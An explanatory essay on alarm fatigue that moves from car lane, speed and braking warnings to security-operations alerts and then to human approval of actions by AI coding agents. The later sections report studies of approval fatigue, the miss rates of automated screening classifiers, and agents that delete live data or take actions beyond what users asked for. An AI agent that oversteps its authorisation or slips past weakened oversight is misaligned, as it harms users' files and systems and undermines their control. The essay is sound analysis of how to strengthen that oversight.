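Accuracy matters as well. In one simulator study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false warnings. In another study, drivers were more willing to keep a steering system on all the time if they thought it detected lane lines consistently. Observers had earlier found that the lane-steering systems owners most often left on also stepped in sooner and prevented more drifts. Owners have little reason to put up with a system that steers only after the car has crossed the line. Together, these findings concern misses and late responses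 as well as false alarms.

In the 2023 data, use was about 2% lower for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, after adjusting for the car's age and maker. Use also fell with mileage in the 2016 data. This is consistent with drivers growing more annoyed as they hear more warnings, though people who drive a lot may differ in other ways.

### Buttons, menus and default settings

After adjustment for maker and other factors, owners in 2023 were 15% more likely to have the lane system on if they controlled it through a menu instead of a button. A menu is an easy way to raise use, but it may do so by making people tolerate a warning they dislike. A carmaker that wants drivers to respond to the warning would also have to find out whether those who leave it on only to avoid the menu still act on it.

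The effect of a menu also depends on how much people want to switch the system off. Mazda sold some models with a button and others with a menu, and owners had the lane system on in at least 99% of the cars in both groups. The models with menus also had a button that disabled several driver aids until the car was next started. Observers recorded only the permanent setting, so they couldn't tell how often owners pressed that button.

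Speed warnings show how much the factory setting matters. These systems get the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both, and alert drivers who exceed it. The warning was on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had one, usually as a flashing or red symbol on the dashboard. Of the 763 cars that could also make a sound, only 14% had the sound on.

Many of the 86% of owners who had the sound off probably never touched the setting. The manual for one Mazda model gives the factory setting as limit displayed and warning off, which is how observers found 77% of the Mazdas. Only 2% of Mazda owners had turned the sound on, compared with 15% of Volvo owners. In a 2024 IIHS survey, more than 60% of American drivers said they would be willing to keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one. They may change their minds after a month of beeping, but the 14% of owners who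 had the sound on is no better a measure of how many would keep it on if it were on by default.

### A warning that starts afresh on every trip

Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to include a speed-limit warning, known in the rules as intelligent speed assistance. A driver can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Carmakers may use a staged warning that begins with a visual signal and adds a sound if the driver doesn't slow down. The delay before the sound depends on the percentage by which the car is over the limit.

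The reset relies on drivers' tendency to leave settings alone, which also kept Mazda's warnings off. A driver who doesn't want the warning has to switch it off on every trip, so one irritating journey doesn't silence it for the life of the car. It also keeps a temporary switch-off from lasting for years, as one did at Guam. Cox and colleagues suggest that American carmakers adopt the reset to increase use of the warnings.

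The reset inconveniences drivers whose cars often get the speed limit wrong. A camera might pick up a sign meant for a side road, or a map might be out of date, and the driver would have to silence the false warnings again every day. The reset applies equally to this driver and to one who switches off correct warnings in order to speed.

The share of warnings that are false depends on the driver as well as the equipment. Suppose a speed warning system shows too low a limit on 3% of the road and the correct limit everywhere else, and that every driver exceeds the wrongly low limits.

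| | Careful driver | Habitual speeder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the road on which the driver speeds | 1% | 30% |
| Share of the road with true warnings | 1% | 30% |
| Share of the road with false warnings | about 3% | about 2% |
| Share of warnings, by distance, that are false | 75% | 7% |

The base-rate problem also applies to speeding warnings. Careful drivers rarely speed, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false, and they have good reason to distrust the system. Speeders could benefit most from it, but their warnings, though nearly all correct, are probably unwelcome. A survey that measures only how many people switch the warning off would mix the two groups.

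The reset also makes it harder to measure how often drivers switch warnings off. IIHS observers record only settings that last from one trip to the next, so a European car at a service centre would appear to have its warning on even if its owner switched it off every morning. An accurate count would require a record of each trip.

### Choosing when the speed warning sounds

Raising a speed warning's threshold removes the warnings that drivers are most likely to think pointless. In the IIHS survey, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% at 1 or 2 mph over. Owners who used the sound were also less likely to have the warning set to start as soon as they passed the limit (53%) than owners whose cars gave only a visual warning (about 70%).

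A speed alert with a higher threshold can still change behaviour. Cox and colleagues cite a 2014 government study in which an audible alert at 8 mph over the limit significantly reduced the time people spent driving more than 8 mph over and more than 20 mph over. They also suggest setting the margin as a percentage of the limit and delaying the sound by a few seconds. A margin of 11% would allow nearly 8 mph over on a 70 mph motorway but less than 3 mph over on a 25 mph street, where a small increase in speed is more dangerous to pedestrians.

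### Brakes that come on for no reason

A driver can check a warning before acting on it, but automatic emergency braking works without the driver's response, so the cry-wolf effect can't delay it. A driver who distrusts the system can only switch it off, and in many cars even that isn't possible. Observers in the 2023 study found that only 293 of 2,384 cars had collision-system settings that the owner could change and that stayed changed after a restart. Automatic braking was on in 93% of those 293 cars. The exception was Ford's F-150 pickup, where 14% of owners had the system off. Ford allows this because equipment on the front bumper, such as a snow plough, could interfere with the system.

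Low switch-off rates are therefore weak evidence that drivers are happy with automatic braking. People whose cars brake needlessly may complain to the regulator instead. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 into needless braking in certain Freightliner trucks. The agency had 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation was still open in late 2026. Truckers commenting on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles also described braking for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend.

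The eighteen complaints don't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many other drivers had the same experience and didn't report it, or how many miles the trucks had covered. Truckers' experiences also don't necessarily apply to cars.

### The American braking rule and its deadline

By the end of 2023, twenty carmakers had fitted automatic braking to at least 95% of their American vehicles under a voluntary agreement. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule, FMVSS 127, that sets a higher standard for all new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, they must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least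 360 lives a year.

The 62 mph requirement forces the car to decide early. If a car approaches a stationary vehicle and can brake at a constant rate, the latest moment at which it can begin is:

time before impact = speed / (2 × deceleration)

To stop in time, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start braking 0.8 seconds before a possible collision when travelling at 25 mph, and 2 seconds before when travelling at 62 mph. Two seconds before a possible collision, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes, or the vehicle ahead may be about to move. The software has to brake before either is clear, so some of its braking will be unnecessary. Braking later would avoid much of this, but the car would fail the test.

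Carmakers have made a similar complaint. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, the president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate and confuse drivers. This is a prediction from an interested party, since the group's members would have to pay for compliance. The group petitioned against the rule in June 2024. That November, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning sounds and displays and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but rejected most of the other requests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) then delayed the clarifications, which were due to take effect on 27 January 2025. The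 group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled, and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* has a similar headline.

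The regulator and the carmakers emphasise different errors. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the brakes did not consistently prevent contact at high speed or in poor light, which means they responded late or not at all. The trade group warns of needless braking. Both could be right about the same equipment, since carmakers might pass the tests just by lowering the threshold for braking, which would also make needless braking more common. More time would help only if carmakers used it to build better detectors.

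The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). If NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save 360 lives a year is right, and carmakers could meet it by 2029 without much needless braking, the delay would lead to many avoidable deaths. NHTSA now doubts that they can meet it in time.

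The standard also includes tests to limit false activations. These tests can reveal that a system brakes for a familiar harmless object, but they can't show how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary use. A car that completed 20 test runs without a false activation could still brake falsely on as many as 14% of such runs, at the 95% confidence level. Engineers can also tune the software to the test scenes, but drivers encounter many other situations, including ones with shadows and guardrails. To show with the same confidence that needless braking happens less than once in 10,000 miles, a carmaker would need about 30,000 miles of varied driving without any needless braking.

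## Security alerts and approval requests from AI coding agents

Drivers can switch off a lane warning they dislike, but security analysts have to answer alarms as part of their job. They work in security operations centres (SOCs), teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Many software developers now have a similar task, answering requests from AI agents that write code and run commands but stop for permission before certain actions. Both groups see long runs of messages, almost none of which involve anything dangerous.

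### Correct alarms with harmless explanations

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The figure in the title is the impression of one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives but that someone still had to look at them. One survey respondent estimated that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

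In the interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from "benign triggers", which correctly match a detection rule but have a legitimate explanation. One analyst had customers who ran many outdated versions of Java, a programming platform. The detection software correctly flagged each one as vulnerable, but the customers accepted the risk. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, which are nuisance alarms. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove them. To stop the Java alerts, for example, the customer has to update Java or the SOC has to record an exception.

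It isn't always clear whether an alarm is false. One company sold a piece of furniture whose name matched a database command, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Whether that alarm was false depends on whether it was meant to report the words or an attack. This ambiguity may partly explain why a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem, while 14 of the 20 people in an Oxford survey agreed that their tools frequently produced them.

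Analysts put little trust in alarms from software that didn't reveal its reasons, and more in alarms from rules they had written themselves. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study likewise trusted warnings whose cause they could see. But analysts who worked for outside customers sometimes forwarded alarms they doubted because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

The interviews can't show how often analysts miss a real attack because of earlier false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe one possible case, the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Distrust of the tool could explain both decisions, but nobody recorded what the Minneapolis team thought of the alarm.

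### How many alerts, and how well analysts judge them

The most widely repeated figures on security alerts come from companies that sell security software. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites one such company, Vectra AI, for the claims that security operations center (SOC) teams receive 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false. Vectra gets figures like these by surveying security professionals, as Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes. It benefits if buyers think their current tools are inadequate. The 83% may also include many benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly detect activity that turns out to be harmless.

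Yang, Iyer and Wang counted 115 million alerts in four years of logs from one security operations center, or about 79,000 a day. They found 11 successful attacks in the same period. More than 11 of the alerts may have been true, because one attack can set off many alerts and failed attacks set them off too.

Analysts can sort alarms fairly well when they take the time. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. At least four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Some of the correct verdicts may therefore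 have been guesses based on how often alarms are false.

### Language models as assistants to analysts

Language models could take over some of the alert sorting, but researchers have mostly measured how analysts use these models. They have much less evidence on whether analysts reach better verdicts with the models in live work.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over 10 months. The most common queries, 31% of the total, were about what a command did. Analysts used the model mainly to make sense of evidence, not to make high-stakes decisions, and only some of them kept using it. The review also covers a 2023 trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, Security Copilot, in which novices using it were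 7% more accurate and about 26% faster.

Other results on whether AI helps people assess security threats are mixed. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants looked for phishing emails or network intrusions alone and then with a language model. The model could improve their performance, although practice may account for some of the gain. The model's confidence was also poorly calibrated, which risked making people rely on it too much. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier AI tool that explained its outputs. Analysts at the security operations center that deployed the tool made little use of it, and it didn't make them more accurate.

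A model that sorts or summarises alerts can also cause analysts to miss attacks by leaving out information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors. Most of the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) didn't want language models making core decisions such as whether an attack was under way. As they handed more work to the models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks they would miss because a model hadn't flagged them.

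### A request that makes no claim of danger

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming task in steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which the user has to approve each command or file change before the agent carries it out.

An intrusion alarm means that software has found some evidence of danger, whereas an approval request means only that the agent's next action belongs to a category that needs permission. Running a project's tests and deleting its database can produce the same kind of request.

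If every command produces a request, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. Putting H = 1 and F = 1 into the earlier formula gives:

share of requests that are dangerous = p / (p + 1 − p) = p

The approval request gives the user no information beyond the base rate of harmful actions. The user has to detect the harmful ones, so the protection the request gives depends on the user's misses and false alarms.

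A harmless request isn't a false alarm, and approving it is correct, but a long run of them can still convince someone that checking isn't worth the effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Nurses can leave an alarm sounding while they do something else, but an agent waits for an answer, so approving is the quickest way for a user to get on with the work.

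### One dangerous request per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on approval fatigue. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

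Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The published totals give the overlap between the testers' refusals and the classifier's blocks.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If testers had also reviewed the commands, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors were independent of the classifier's. The shortfall may be because those commands looked less dangerous to people too.

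Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been working faster or doing different tasks.

If the timing was random, the decline is good evidence that people check less carefully as a session goes on, but it doesn't show why. Habituation, tiredness, or a growing belief that the requests were harmless would each produce it. That belief would be reasonable after 50 harmless requests in a row.

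### How far the experiment applies to real projects

The 13.6% that testers refused may be lower than the share that developers would refuse on their own projects, where approving the wrong command might destroy months of code. Testers had little to lose and might have assumed that nothing in the study environment mattered. However, being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual.

The experiment also compared people and the classifier only on dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. Judging the classifier requires knowing its false-alarm rate too, which Anthropic had measured separately.

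Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish. The article announced that automated screening would become the default for new sessions on several plans, and reported that business customers who used screening completed about 25% more code submissions. This doesn't make the result wrong, but Anthropic designed the comparison and built the system that performed better in it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the article, Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests don't make people behave safely. He pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim about the classifier's resistance to malicious instructions.

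Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the screened ones included a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live database. But users had chosen their own mode, and may have used screening for different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged trivial problems more often in screened sessions, that alone would lower their percentage.

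### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suggests that such a high rate means many users are clicking by reflex. But the rate alone can't show that, just as a high override rate for drug alerts can't show that doctors are careless.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would refuse the 100 dangerous ones and approve the other 99.9%. Actual users, who approve 97%, would refuse 3,000, and those could include all 100 dangerous requests or none of them. Anthropic's earlier post gave the approval rate as 93%. The rise to 97% could come from less careful users or from agents that propose fewer bad actions.

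Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything. But a user can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. The gap between 39% and 3% may largely reflect how often users find something to object to, rather than how closely they look.

The figures for users who avoid permission requests are more direct evidence of disuse. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system). Among active command-line users, 49.5% have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules almost as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all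 users or only of those with a rule.

Some of this is reasonable. The 62% includes people who silenced requests for one harmless command, and skipping requests may also be sensible inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage.

### Developers on their own projects

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their ordinary work with coding agents. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools (36%).

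| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Reviewed most or all of the agent's code carefully | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Knew of a security incident or worrying practice | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The difference between developers who reviewed code carefully and the rest wasn't statistically significant. A developer can read every line an agent writes and still pay little attention to the commands it runs, some of which can't be seen in the code.

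Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after adjusting for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people check. But these are self-reports, and developers who think more about security may be more willing to admit lapses.

Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly what has changed in a file) said they less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs, but a diff also gives developers something concrete to examine. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290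 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the requests gave users too little information to judge them; a few involved both problems. Like the complaints about needless braking, these reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

### Fewer requests

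Letting users set rules in advance should reduce interruptions and leave them more attention for the remaining requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

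One group approved or refused every action, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as deleting things. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the third group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. So having fewer requests didn't make people more careful with those they got, at least in a session this short. Total time wasn't reliably lower either, once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

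The group that reviewed every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of the excessive actions, as Yan's figures imply. The higher share of bad requests may explain much of the difference, because 7 of the group's 18 requests should have been refused, while the testers saw only one such request in a whole session. The group had also practiced on examples first, and their requests described each action in everyday terms. People who check requests fairly well when many are bad may do poorly when almost all are safe, as in real use.

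An agent could also learn from past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may be a sign of fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep taking actions, without asking, that the user had approved carelessly.

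### Reviewing whole plans

Another proposal is for the user to approve a plan at the start instead of approving each step. This replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, made when it is still easy to change course.

Plan review can catch the problems that developers most often notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding may be obvious in a plan, but a dangerous command may not appear there. For example, a plan to "clean up old files" could be reasonable, but the agent might then choose the wrong files to delete.

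In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan could then lead people to watch the steps less closely. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seemed to want to review both the plan and the steps, since 65% also wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

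### Automated screening

Anthropic's classifier reviews each action that isn't on a list of safe ones and blocks those that seem dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. Its quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The last three rows of the table apply the error rates from these tests to 100,000 actions, assuming that 100 are dangerous.

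| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 99,900 | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Adding the second stage works much like raising a threshold. Because the test included only 52 dangerous cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then.

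Even with both stages, most blocks would be false at this base rate. These false alarms affect people less than those in a hospital do, because the agent receives the block and usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't reduce anyone's trust or attention.

Switching to the classifier clearly improves safety for users who skip approval requests altogether, but Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that it is arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check every action. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

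### Whether screening leaves people out of practice

Mitchell and colleagues object that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who hasn't looked at a command for hours might then have to judge an agent that has repeatedly tried something doubtful. But a request that follows several blocks is more like a warning, because the blocks are evidence that something may be wrong.

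The tester experiment weakens the argument that answering requests keeps people in practice, because testers became worse at spotting danger after 50 requests. Approving harmless commands is probably not much practice at recognising harmful ones. Developers who stop reading commands for a year may still lose the ability to understand them, but the experiment lasted only one session, which is too short to test this.

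Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, training to recognise fatigue, rotating the people who supervise, and regular work that maintains their skills. Conklin and colleagues propose a similar approach for submarine crews who monitor security alerts, in which software would handle more of the alerts when the crew was busy but would periodically require a person to review a sample. They haven't yet tested this.

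A company could also use Anthropic's method on its own developers by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that can't run. The company could then measure how many of these requests they catch on real projects, and seeing apparently dangerous requests more often might keep them more alert. But developers who learned that dangerous-looking requests were usually tests might take a real one less seriously.
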